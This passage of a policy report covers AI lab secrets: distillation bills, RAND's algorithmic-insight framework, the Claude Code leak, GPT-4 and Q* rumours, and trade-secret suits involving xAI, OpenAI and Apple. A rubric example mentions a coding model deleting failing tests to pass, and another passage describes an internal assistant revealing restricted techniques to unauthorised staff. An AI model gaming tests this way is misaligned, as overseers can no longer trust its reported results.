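Despite its title, the bill wouldn't settle whether distillation is theft of a trade secret. According to CNAS, the State Department would regularly assess distillation campaigns and keep a public list of those responsible. Officials would have to decide whether to put them on the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign companies, and the president could freeze their assets. The government could use these foreign policy tools against Moonshot whether or not a court would find it liable, but not against an American company that distilled Claude.

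FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the bill separates lawful distillation from theft. Critics disagree, and 何 reports their concern that it relies too much on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. A lab could in effect widen the scope of federal sanctions by changing its terms. The critics would limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and would require the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company it names.

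Both changes seem sensible. The first would still cover everything Anthropic alleged in February. The second would address the main weakness in the accusations so far, which is that outsiders can check very little of the evidence.

A separate, milder bipartisan bill would have NIST, the government's standards institute, work on guidance for companies (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

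The labs also share information with each other. Anthropic passes technical indicators to other labs, cloud companies and the authorities. OpenAI told the Frontier Model Forum about the July campaign because other companies' models had the same weakness. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. A distiller can divide its requests among several companies, so each sees only a small part of a campaign and may not recognise it.

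CNAS identifies two legal worries that slow the sharing of information about distillation. Competitors may fear that exchanging information would break antitrust law, and the Stored Communications Act restricts what a company may reveal about its customers' messages and records. For ordinary cyberattacks, the government advised companies in 2014 that properly designed sharing shouldn't break antitrust law, and Congress added a formal exemption in 2015. Neither the advice nor the exemption clearly covers distillation, because the distiller uses a commercial service and doesn't break into a network or install malware.

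CNAS propose that companies share hashes, short codes computed from suspicious prompts, so that two labs could tell whether they had received the same prompt without revealing it to each other. Exact matching would miss prompts that a distiller had slightly reworded, so the labs would also need to compare accounts and traffic patterns. The forum would need more members too. xAI hadn't joined when CNAS published their study in June 2026, and the US agencies later listed its Grok models among those that Chinese companies had distilled.

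## Architecture, training methods and private data

Distillation lets a rival imitate what a model does, but it usually reveals little about how the lab built the model. That knowledge can be worth more than the model itself, because a rival can apply it to every model it trains afterwards. Leaks of such knowledge are also harder to identify, because there may be no file to copy and two people who discuss the same technique can reveal very different amounts.

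### What RAND counts as an algorithmic insight

RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, its attempt to define this kind of secret and work out how to protect it, in July 2026. By its definition, an algorithmic insight is a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that "materially" improves an AI system, for example by making it more efficient, more capable or easier to deploy. RAND sorts insights into three categories:

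- Training insights improve a model before or during its main training. They include new architectures, ways of keeping a training run stable, and scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more computation and data.
- Post-training insights improve a model that already exists, typically at low cost. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the kinds of answer people prefer.
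- Inference insights make a finished model run faster or answer better. They include compression and harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that tells it which tools it can use and how.

The categories overlap. For example, RAND's main text lists harnesses under inference, while an appendix lists very similar frameworks under post-training. The overlap matters little, because RAND doesn't base its recommended protections on the category.

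RAND excludes weights, raw datasets and computing power. It also excludes public knowledge about machine learning, unless a lab has built that knowledge into a proprietary implementation.

RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight doesn't require secrecy. One of RAND's main examples is the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Trade secrets can also be things other than algorithmic insights, such as customer lists. The definition is useful for deciding what might deserve protection, but a lab needs a separate test for when it has lost a trade secret.

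### Why some insights get out more easily

According to RAND, four properties influence how hard an insight is to protect. The first is size, because a person can memorise a short idea but not a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code. The second is how many engineers need the insight for their jobs, because each of them could pass it on. The third is the medium, since a lab can't protect a slide, a program and somebody's memory in the same way. The fourth is whether outsiders can observe the insight. Competitors could easily notice and copy the idea of a model that reasons before it answers, but a subtle training trick may leave no sign in the model's behaviour.

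How well an insight transfers to other models, hardware and tasks, and how long it stays ahead of the competition, mostly affect how much a rival would want it.

RAND found no strong correlation between how valuable a lab's ideas are and how complicated they are, so a valuable idea may be easy to steal. The transformer's central mechanism, for example, is simple enough that someone could have leaked it in a phone call. RAND cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a simple idea that halves the computation is equivalent to about eight months of the whole field's progress.

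### What the experts' ratings can show

RAND based its security findings largely on a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and ten more contributed in their own time. They rated how feasible it would be for five classes of attacker to obtain insights in various ways, and how well different protections would work. RAND also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

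The final list has 44 ways of obtaining a lab's insights. RAND carried over 38 from its earlier study of model weights and added six, mainly because people can communicate an insight without moving a file. The experts rated human channels as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from an amateur with $1,000 and a few days to a state agency with up to $1 billion. RAND particularly emphasises employees who unintentionally say too much in a casual conversation or a conference talk, which requires no bribery or blackmail.

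These ratings are expert opinions about what is possible. The experts gave yes-or-no answers, which RAND combined and converted to a five-point scale. A high score means that many of them thought an attack was feasible, but doesn't show that attackers often try it or that it usually works. Asking experts is still a sensible way to plan defences, because labs publish very little about their losses and outsiders can't calculate how often each kind of theft succeeds. A lab should take a weakness seriously if specialists in hardware, software and espionage all expect it.

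The choice of experts also affects the result. RAND lists only one participant with expertise in AI research and three with expertise in human intelligence attacks, which work by influencing people. Some participants with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protections were worth the cost, while those from the intelligence world mostly thought them essential against states. A panel with more people from either group would probably have given different ratings.

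RAND chose not to assess how much damage the loss of a particular insight would do. An amateur may well be able to get a researcher talking at a party, but could learn anything from a vague hint to a full set of instructions.

### The same recipe as code, document and memory

As RAND points out, a lab can hold the same training recipe in code, in an internal document and in its developers' heads at once. What counts as a leak differs for each, and so does the evidence.

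An engineer who copies the code to a personal account has exfiltrated it. The code leaks when someone else gets access to the account, or when the engineer leaves the lab and keeps a copy without the right to do so. The lab's systems will often have a record of the transfer. If a rival uses the code, its version may contain the same variable names and harmless mistakes, which would be good evidence of copying because two teams are unlikely to make identical mistakes by chance.

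A document leaks as soon as an unauthorised person reads it, whether or not they keep a copy. The lab can usually see who opened or downloaded the file, but not who else was looking at the screen. At the fourth of RAND's five security levels for insights, a lab would mark each recipient's copy differently, so that it could identify the source if the document turned up elsewhere. The marks wouldn't help much if the reader had taken notes in their own words.

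Researchers who change jobs still remember recipes they learned legitimately and can't unlearn. A recipe leaks when they explain it to their new colleagues or use it in a rival's training run, not when they change jobs. The old lab might find a revealing message, but it is more likely to notice only that a rival has started doing something similar, which the rival may have discovered independently.

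Labs and prosecutors are therefore much more likely to discover copied files than careless conversations. Google, for example, began investigating Linwei Ding after it noticed an upload. A list of known cases would make copying look like the main danger even if most secrets got out through conversation.

RAND also describes a newer kind of leak, which happens inside a lab. An internal AI assistant may have access to code that some of its users aren't allowed to see, and it can reveal a restricted technique to them when they ask about something else. This is strictly a leak, because the employee wasn't authorised to know, but most labs would presumably treat it as a permissions fault unless the information spread further.

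### How much detail makes a leak

Suppose a lab discovers that its models get better at mathematics if they practise on problems of the right difficulty. An employee could reveal this at several levels of detail:

- That the technique exists: the lab chooses problems by difficulty, and it helps.
- How it works: the lab regularly tests the model and trains it on problems it solves about half the time.
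- The settings that make it work: how often the lab repeats the test, which success rates count as "about half", and how many easier problems it mixes in.
- The failures that led to it: the lab also tried starting with the easiest problems and grouping them by topic, but neither helped larger models.

The failures can be worth more than they seem. Suppose there are 16 plausible ways to choose the problems, only one works on large models, and each costs $2 million to test. A rival that tries them one at a time in random order will need 8.5 tests on average to reach the right one, at a cost of $17 million. If an employee tells the rival about 12 that failed, but nothing about the one that worked, only four remain. The rival will then need 2.5 tests on average, at a cost of $5 million, saving $12 million.

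By contrast, if the rival hears that one of the 16 works, but not which one, the expected cost stays at $17 million, although the rival might then decide that the search is worth paying for.

A leak should be defined as a disclosure that would save a competent rival a substantial part of the work. For most techniques, this means the disclosure must explain how the technique works. Revealing only that a technique exists is usually not enough, because labs often announce the techniques they use and competitors can guess others from the product. If it were enough, almost every accurate rumour would count as a leak.

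The definition of a leak shouldn't require the exact settings, because a good lab can often find workable ones through routine experiments once it understands the idea. If the definition did require them, a Google researcher could have explained the transformer to a competitor in early 2017, before Google published it, and it wouldn't have counted as a leak.

Learning whether a method works can be extremely valuable, even without any details of it. If a lab has spent $1 billion to find out whether an unfashionable approach works, a one-word answer could change a rival's whole research budget. Under this test, that answer would count as a leak, because it would spare the rival a very expensive experiment. Such cases are probably rare, since the answer only helps a rival that already knows what to try.

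A lab can also limit the level of detail its own employees see. In one of RAND's examples, a researcher who curates data needs to understand how a secret training recipe responds to different mixtures of data. At the third security level, she gets a summary of those effects but none of the recipe's techniques or configurations. Someone who broke into her account would learn something useful but would not get the recipe.

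### Types of private data

RAND's distinction between raw data and methods works well for a plain collection of web pages, but less well for material that people create specifically to train models.

A raw corpus is a large collection of text, code, images or other material used to train a model. A rival that copies one saves the cost of collecting, licensing and cleaning it. The rival may also learn something about the lab's methods, because comparing the corpus with the public web could show which pages the lab threw out.

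Preference labels record which of two answers a person preferred. A lab typically uses them to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). With scores of 2 and 1, the chance is about 73%. The lab then trains its main model to write answers with high scores. A single label is worth almost nothing to a rival, but a million of them would let it train its own reward model and reproduce much of the lab's standard for a good answer.

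A training environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises a task. For coding, it might contain a program with a bug, an instruction to fix it, and hidden tests to check the repair. A rival can use a stolen environment directly. If the tests become public, the lab also loses a way of measuring progress, because models may train on the answers.

Grading rubrics list what a good answer should contain and how many points each part is worth. They are useful for tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing a legal memo. During training, another model can grade each attempt against the rubric, and the grade becomes the reward.

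A lab can store thousands of rubrics as data, one for each task, but they are also part of the training method because their points determine what the model learns to do. For example, a coding rubric might take off five points if the model deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. A rival who read this rubric would learn that the lab penalises this behaviour, how serious the lab considers it compared with other faults, and probably that an earlier model did it.

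RAND notes that post-training insights often combine a training recipe with "human or model-generated supervision" and the tools for repeating the process. A rubric is a form of supervision, so it arguably counts as an algorithmic insight even if the lab labels it as data.

Outside firms can lose such material too. A breach at the AI recruiting start-up Mercor exposed AI training information, according to the OECD incident entry *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships*.

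### The Claude Code leak

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding assistant. Claude Code combines a Claude model with a harness that developers install on their own computers. Anthropic released version 2.1.88 on 30 March through npm, a public registry for software packages. Software companies normally scramble code like this before they distribute it, but this version included a source map, a debugging file that can be used to recover the original code, as *Inside Claude Code* explains. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive of the full source code on Anthropic's cloud storage.

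Chaofan Shou found the file and posted about it on X. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the code had more than 512,000 lines in nearly 2,000 files. Anthropic withdrew the release, but developers had already made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub.

The code showed how the harness instructs Claude to use other software and how its memory system works. It also contained dozens of switches for features that seemed finished but Anthropic hadn't released. One would let Claude Code keep working in the background while the user was idle, and another would let it review a session and apply the lessons in later ones. Axios also reported that the leak included internal data on how Anthropic's models performed.

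The leak didn't include the weights of any Claude model, and Anthropic said the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. A harness doesn't need the code or data used to train the model, so its source code wouldn't normally contain those either.

A harness can be an algorithmic insight under RAND's definition, and Claude Code's harness leaked in full working detail. At least some of Claude Code's abilities come from the harness rather than the model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*), so a competitor could study the harness to improve its own product.

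However, outside developers had already reverse-engineered Claude Code, so a patient competitor could have worked out much of how the released features worked. Axios considers the roadmap of unreleased features the main new information, which seems right. The test for techniques doesn't fit a roadmap very well, because the existence of an unannounced product can be most of the secret.

### "Not a security breach"

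Anthropic described the event as "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". This is accurate, because nobody had to break in, but it was still a large leak. The company acknowledged that the release contained "some internal source code", which greatly understates half a million lines.

Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Nolan that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal release checks. Anthropic denied that anyone had bypassed its safeguards. If Anthropic is right, the safeguards failed to stop the file.

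California's SB 53 didn't require Anthropic to report the leak, because its rule on stolen material covers only weights. But on 2 April Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Dario Amodei asking for an explanation and warning of potential national security risks, according to Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026). His concern would be much better founded if the weights had leaked, since anyone who copies the harness still needs a model to run in it. Paz had a narrower and more plausible worry, that details of Anthropic's internal interfaces and processes could help sophisticated attackers look for ways around its safeguards.

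### Can leaked code still be a trade secret?

The law firm Venable warns in *When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026) that widespread disclosure can end trade secret protection, and that removing copies from websites doesn't restore it. With more than 40,000 copies in circulation, Anthropic would struggle to argue that anything in the code was still unknown to its competitors. It could still protect secrets that the code didn't reveal, such as its training methods.

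Anthropic might also, in principle, have a claim against a competitor who downloaded the code in the first hour, before it spread, knew that Anthropic had published it by mistake, and used it straight away. But Anthropic would have to identify that competitor and show that the code was still secret at the time. Developers were copying and analysing it within hours, so any such claim could cover only a very short period.

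A defendant could also argue that Anthropic hadn't taken reasonable measures to keep the code secret. The Innovation Attorney, in *The Claude Source Code Leak*, treats accidental publication through a public registry as a failure of reasonable measures by itself. That seems too strict as a general rule, but Anthropic had already accidentally exposed the source of an early version of Claude Code in February 2025. Shortly before the March leak, it had also left close to 3,000 internal files publicly available, including a draft announcement of its Mythos model. A judge might excuse the first exposure of Claude Code's source but be much less lenient about the second.

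Copyright doesn't depend on secrecy, so it was a better tool than trade secret law for removing copies. Anthropic's request to GitHub initially hit about 8,100 repositories, before the company narrowed it to one repository and 96 copies, according to *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*. Venable warns that overbroad requests like this can disrupt legitimate projects and damage a company's credibility.

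A project called Claw-Code, which grew out of the leak, rewrote the code in Python, and 100,000 GitHub users bookmarked it. Copyright protects the way a programmer expresses an idea in code, but not the idea itself, so a sufficiently independent rewrite may be legal. Courts haven't yet decided how this applies when an AI system does the rewriting. The law firm Bean, Kinney & Korman suggests that putting leaked code into an AI system could itself breach a contract or misappropriate a trade secret. The trade secret claim is weaker if the code is no longer secret.

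Anthropic's use of AI to write Claude Code may also weaken its copyright in the code. The tool's lead engineer has said publicly that it wrote all of his recent contributions to it, as Bean, Kinney & Korman note. US copyright law generally doesn't protect material generated entirely by AI, though it can protect a person's selection, arrangement and editing of that material. Trade secret law doesn't require a human author. A lab that lets AI write its code therefore depends more on keeping the code secret, and may have few rights left to enforce if it publishes the code by accident.

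## Rumour, hiring and independent discovery

The accidental release of Claude Code was easy to recognise as a leak because it left a file, a date and a public record of who had published it. Most know-how leaves a lab less visibly. Researchers change jobs, talk to friends at other companies, publish papers, and work out for themselves what a rival must have done. Diffusion is the gradual spread of knowledge in these ways, without any single release. A lab can investigate a leak, sue over it or report it, but it can't do much about diffusion except try to stay ahead.

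### Four marks of a leak

Four marks can help to tell a leak from diffusion:

- a datable event, such as an upload or a meeting
- an identifiable source who had access to the secret
- an artefact, such as a file, or a specific detail
- a recipient who could not have had the information otherwise

A date is useful evidence, but a leak can happen without anyone being able to date it. For example, a researcher might explain a training method at a party, and nobody might remember which evening it was. Diffusion also involves dates that are easy to look up, such as a researcher's first day at a rival lab, but starting a job doesn't disclose anything.

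The source's identity matters mainly for deciding whom to blame. The posting of LLaMA's weights on 4chan was obviously a leak, even though nobody knows for certain who posted them.

Specific details are stronger evidence, but a precise detail is not always useful. A rival may gain less from learning the exact number of layers in a model than from hearing that a lab rewards only the final answer during training. The detail has to save a competent rival a substantial part of the work.

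The recipient's position is the most important mark of a leak and the hardest to prove. A sensible test is whether the recipient would have had the information at about the same time anyway. Testing whether it could ever have discovered the information would exclude almost everything, because a good lab could eventually discover most of its rivals' methods. Trade secret law applies a related test when it excludes information that is generally known or readily ascertainable.

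A disclosure is a leak if it gives useful detail to someone who lacked it. The date and the source help to prove that it happened. If a lab has only noticed that a rival's new model resembles its own, it has not established any of these four things.

### The reports about GPT-4

OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's design in March 2023, so outsiders tried to work it out. A chart that gave the model 100 trillion parameters had already spread on social media, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had dismissed it. The news site Semafor reported one trillion. In June the programmer George Hotz said on the *Latent Space* podcast that GPT-4 combined eight models of 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the AI software PyTorch, wrote that he might have heard the same.

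In July the research firm SemiAnalysis published a much fuller account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023). The firm reported that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers and was a mixture of experts, a design in which parts of the network exist in several versions, called experts, and the model selects a few of them for each token. GPT-4 supposedly had 16 experts and used two at a time, so only about 280 billion parameters were active for each token.

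Hotz and SemiAnalysis agreed on the size, since 8 × 220 billion is 1.76 trillion, but not on the number of experts. They may have had separate sources with partial knowledge, or one original figure may have changed as people repeated it. SemiAnalysis's numbers are consistent with each other. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so 280 billion active parameters and the reported 13 trillion tokens give about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the firm's figure of 2.15 × 10²⁵. This only weakly confirms the numbers, because anyone with the parameter and token counts could have calculated the number of operations.

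OpenAI doesn't appear to have confirmed any of these details. The nearest thing to confirmation came in March 2024, when Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said in a speech that OpenAI's best model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. Huang was well placed to know, but he could also have been repeating the published figure.

Competitors could have learned about mixtures of experts without these reports. Google researchers had described one with 1.2 trillion parameters, GLaM, in 2021, and Mistral released its own, Mixtral, in December 2023. But a rival could still have learned from the reports that OpenAI considered the design worth using in its largest model. SemiAnalysis also gave reasons why OpenAI had chosen so few experts, which might have saved a rival an expensive experiment.

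If SemiAnalysis was broadly right, someone with access had probably leaked the information to an outsider. By the time Hotz spoke about it in public, it seems to have been ordinary gossip in the field. Nobody outside the lab could say when it had leaked or who was responsible.

Numbers that circulate in this way can also be wrong. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Outsiders who see a capable model may assume that the lab used a lot of computation to train it, when much of its capability comes from better methods. If that caused the error, Anthropic's methods hadn't spread far. Kaplan's statement is good evidence against trusting outside estimates of Anthropic's computation, but weaker evidence against the GPT-4 reports, which seem to have come at least partly from insiders.

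### From Q* to R1

In November 2023, in the days around Altman's brief dismissal by OpenAI's board, Reuters reported that researchers at the company had sent the board a letter warning about a powerful discovery. Some employees thought a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") might be a breakthrough. They were optimistic about its future because it could reportedly solve mathematical problems at the level of schoolchildren. Reuters had not seen the letter. Altman told The Verge that he had no particular comment on "that unfortunate leak".

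Altman's reply more or less confirmed a leak, but the reports didn't explain how Q* worked. Many outsiders guessed from the name that it combined Q-learning, a technique for learning which actions lead to the best results, with A*, an algorithm for searching possible routes. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry. According to Reuters, the project resembled a method Stanford researchers had published in 2022, in which a model trains on its own successful reasoning.

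OpenAI confirmed the general approach in September 2024, when it released a preview of o1. It said it had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to teach the model to reason at length before answering. Results improved with more of this training and with more time to reason. OpenAI kept the training recipe and the model's full reasoning secret.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that performed about as well as o1 on many tests, and a paper explaining its training. The paper also described an experimental version, R1-Zero. To train it, DeepSeek gave a base model problems whose answers a computer could check and had it write a group of attempts at each. DeepSeek then adjusted the model to make attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%.

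DeepSeek also tried grading each step of the model's reasoning and a form of tree search, and reported that neither had worked well. Anybody who had taken the name Q* as a clue about search could therefore have wasted a lot of money.

Other groups developed similar methods at about the same time. Moonshot published one on the same day as DeepSeek, also without tree search. In November 2024, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, had described training on automatically checked answers. Within days of R1's release, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect for less than $30 in a small model that played a number game.

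Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. His statement is very good evidence of independent discovery, because OpenAI had strong reasons to deny it. OpenAI was also accusing DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. Both claims could be true, since a lab can discover a training method independently and still train on a rival's outputs.

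The Q* reports probably encouraged other labs to take reasoning more seriously, but they didn't give away the method. OpenAI itself provided a much better hint when it launched o1. It showed that the approach worked, named the type of training and gave rivals a product to compare their models with. R1 followed about four months later.

### When small hints add up

The hardest case for the four marks is a method that gets out in pieces, none of which is worth much by itself.

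Take the earlier example of a rival testing 16 plausible methods at $2 million each, of which only one works. Now four employees of the lab that knows the answer each drop a hint, and each hint rules out half of the remaining options:

| Hints heard | Options left | Average tests needed | Saved by the latest hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 8.5 | – |
| 1 | 8 | 4.5 | $8 million |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | $4 million |
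| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | $2 million |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | $1 million |

After the fourth hint the rival has the method, although no employee disclosed it. The first hint saved the rival the most money, but only because it came first. If the employees had spoken in the opposite order, the same remark would have saved $1 million instead of $8 million, so there is no obvious way to divide the blame among them.

A reasonable rule would be to count the hints as a single leak if one person or organisation set out to collect them, and as diffusion otherwise. It would be a leak if a company interviewed twenty of a rival's engineers and asked each of them one narrow question in order to piece together a secret, but diffusion if a researcher heard four remarks at conferences over two years and eventually saw how they fit together. Investigators could look for evidence of deliberate collection, such as a list of interview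 questions or notes that combine the answers.

A lab loses the same secret whether or not anyone planned to collect it, so a lab deciding how freely its staff can talk should worry about both cases. But if nobody planned the collection, the lab has nobody to sue and no event to report.

### xAI v. Li

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, has sued both an engineer who allegedly copied its secrets and the lab he was about to join.

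In its *Complaint* (2025) against Xuechen Li, xAI says he was one of its first 20 or so engineers, helped train Grok and had access to every part of the company's technology. xAI alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He resigned three days later to join OpenAI. xAI says he renamed and compressed the files and deleted logs to hide the copying, then later admitted it in a handwritten document with his lawyer present. Li has denied wrongdoing, and the case was still active in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026).

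If xAI's account is right, the case has a date, a named source and a set of files. The recipient is less clear, because the complaint concerns copying to Li's own storage, and he had been allowed to see the material as an employee. The copying would still amount to a leak once he left with a copy he had no right to keep. California's incident-reporting law wouldn't have required xAI to report the loss of source code, even if the law had been in force that summer.

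xAI also defines its secrets very broadly. It claims that trade secrets protect "nearly all" of its developments, including weights, training data, tuning methods and system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. But xAI had published system prompts for Grok in May 2025, and it can't claim those as secrets. The code Li allegedly copied is a much better candidate.

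The FBI searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. In September a judge ordered him not to take a role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that its information had been deleted, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. Sarah Tishler, a trade secret lawyer, describes these events in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. Li argued that answering xAI's questions could incriminate him, and the judge allowed him to refuse on a question-by-question basis.

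### xAI v. OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI separately in September 2025, after eight of its engineers and executives had left in quick succession, nearly all for OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again.

Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) recounts how Lin went through the employees one by one. Li had allegedly uploaded the whole code base, and another employee had allegedly copied files that included a recording of a meeting about xAI's plans. Both had also exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter. Two others had kept work chats on their own devices, one had tried and failed to open an xAI document after starting at OpenAI, and two apparently hadn't taken anything.

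Lin accepted that xAI might have claims against a couple of these people. But xAI had sued only OpenAI, and xAI hadn't alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged anyone to steal or that the employees used stolen secrets there. A new employee's "mere possession" of secrets wasn't enough to support a claim against OpenAI. Lin also refused xAI a six-month pause to look for more evidence, because xAI should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

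xAI's amended complaint concentrated on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It alleged that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and wanted to know how xAI had built Grok 4. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case with prejudice, which means that xAI can't file the same claims again. Asking candidates about past projects was a routine part of hiring, she ruled, and a different rule could make employers liable whenever they did it, as Bloomberg Government reported. xAI appealed in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

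Lin's rule seems right for ordinary interviews. If a general question about someone's work amounted to encouraging theft, an experienced researcher could hardly apply for a job. Under the rule, a recruiter could still be encouraging theft by asking for files or making an offer depend on them.

Labs can still struggle to prove that a rival used a secret, because the rival usually holds the best evidence. Tishler points out that even a model's developers often can't explain why it has a particular ability, so an outsider has little chance of tracing that ability to a stolen file. xAI made this harder for itself by winning an early court order that kept Li out of OpenAI, because it then couldn't plausibly argue that he had used its code there.

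Courts sometimes infer use of a trade secret from circumstantial evidence. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a start-up showed advanced self-driving abilities ten weeks after an employee left WeRide. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time, and the court granted a preliminary injunction. A frontier lab would find this argument harder to make. OpenAI was releasing better models every few months before Li applied for a job there, so another improvement wouldn't have proved much.

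### Skills, secrets and non-compete agreements

A useful way to tell a researcher's skills from a former employer's secrets is to ask whether the researcher would still have to run the experiment. When a training run becomes unstable, a skilled researcher knows what to try, while someone with a secret already knows which setting fixed the problem in a particular model. An interviewer can safely ask how a candidate would approach the problem, but not which setting fixed it at the former employer.

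What counts as a trade secret changes as knowledge spreads. In early 2024, an OpenAI researcher who told a rival that rewarding correct final answers could produce long, careful reasoning would have given away something valuable. After DeepSeek published its paper, this was general knowledge, though the exact mixture of problems and rewards that OpenAI used could still be secret.

Employers outside California can avoid some of these arguments with non-compete agreements, which stop people from joining a rival for a fixed period. California voids these agreements in almost all cases, and most of the leading American labs have their headquarters there. Its courts also reject the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, under which an employer can argue that a former employee's new job is so similar to the old one that they are bound to use the employer's secrets. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002),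 a California appeals court reasoned that the doctrine would in effect create a non-compete agreement after the fact.

A lab in California therefore has to wait until it has evidence that someone took, disclosed or used a secret, or threatened to. This rule makes secrets harder to keep, but it also lets labs hire the people they need, and California's technology companies have done very well under it. xAI, founded in 2023, could hardly have built a frontier model in two years without hiring people who had learned the work at other labs.

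### Apple v. OpenAI

Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI is a better test than xAI's of when mass hiring becomes misappropriation, although it concerns consumer hardware rather than AI models. Apple says more than 400 of its former employees work at OpenAI. On 10 July 2026, it sued OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware subsidiary io Products, and two of those employees, Tang Tan (OpenAI's chief hardware officer) and Chang Liu (an engineer).

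Apple alleges that Liu kept a company laptop, found he could still reach Apple's network storage, and downloaded dozens of files (JURIST, *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit*, 2026). Tan allegedly asked Apple employees to bring designs and prototypes when OpenAI was recruiting them. According to Fortune (2026), Apple supports its claims against the two men with messages from its own devices, while its claims against OpenAI as a company are broader.

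OpenAI's first detailed public reply, *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), argues that Apple often fails to cut off departing employees' access to its files, leaving them with access they neither want nor know about. It includes messages in which Apple employees asked Liu technical questions for weeks after he left, until one of them called the conversation "highly irregular" and asked to be removed from it. Liu had also left his account signed in on a former colleague's laptop and warned that his new employer's information might appear there, so OpenAI could have accidentally lost secrets to Apple through the same kind of lingering access.

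The messages help explain why Liu might have looked at Apple's files, but they wouldn't justify using one at OpenAI, as Apple accused him of doing in August. *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs* (Welch, 2026) quotes Apple as alleging that he used a confidential circuit schematic in his work there. The defendants' expert reported no evidence that Liu had used an alleged trade secret file with any AI platform, but that finding doesn't cover other uses.

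On 13 October Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over the guides and scripts that its consumer hardware group used to interview Apple candidates, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). These documents could show whether OpenAI was asking ordinary interview questions or systematically collecting details about Apple's products. Davila refused a request for all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries. He also put off requests about "Apple Originated Information" because Apple hadn't defined the term clearly enough.

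OpenAI made a similar accusation against Apple the next day. It told the court that a former Apple employee had worked at OpenAI for six months, sent more than 100 confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts, and then returned to Apple. *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that he allegedly sent some of the files on his last day. OpenAI also alleged that he later presented the product to Apple executives (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Accuses Ex-Employee Now At Apple Of Taking Files On Unreleased Device*). Apple replied that it had looked for OpenAI's confidential information and found none.

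The alleged presentation is the most important part of OpenAI's accusation. Files in a personal account would show only what the employee did, and xAI's case against OpenAI had the same weakness. If the employee presented a competitor's unreleased product to Apple executives, Apple itself received the secret, and the executives could hardly have mistaken the presentation for a routine discussion of past work.

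On 16 October the judge approved an agreement that barred the defendants from using Apple's confidential information and let Apple's expert inspect copies of devices and accounts that held it. The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) notes that the agreement didn't decide whether anyone had taken a trade secret. OpenAI countersued on 27 November and accused Apple of creating a situation that let it accuse almost any departing employee of theft. According to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026), Apple denied the claims and pointed out that the court had ordered OpenAI to stop using Apple's information. That omits OpenAI's agreement to the order.

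Both companies may be partly right. Tilley's *How an Apple iCloud Policy Fueled Employee Leaks Ahead of OpenAI Suit* describes a long history of people accidentally keeping confidential material when they leave Apple. An accidental copy is still a leak, but it becomes much more serious if someone opens the file at a new job and uses it.

### How long a secret lasts

Diffusion and independent discovery limit how long a secret is worth protecting. Suppose a secret method makes training s times as efficient, and the rest of the field becomes g times as efficient each year through other improvements. Rivals will match the secret's efficiency gain in t years, where gᵗ = s, so t = ln s / ln g.

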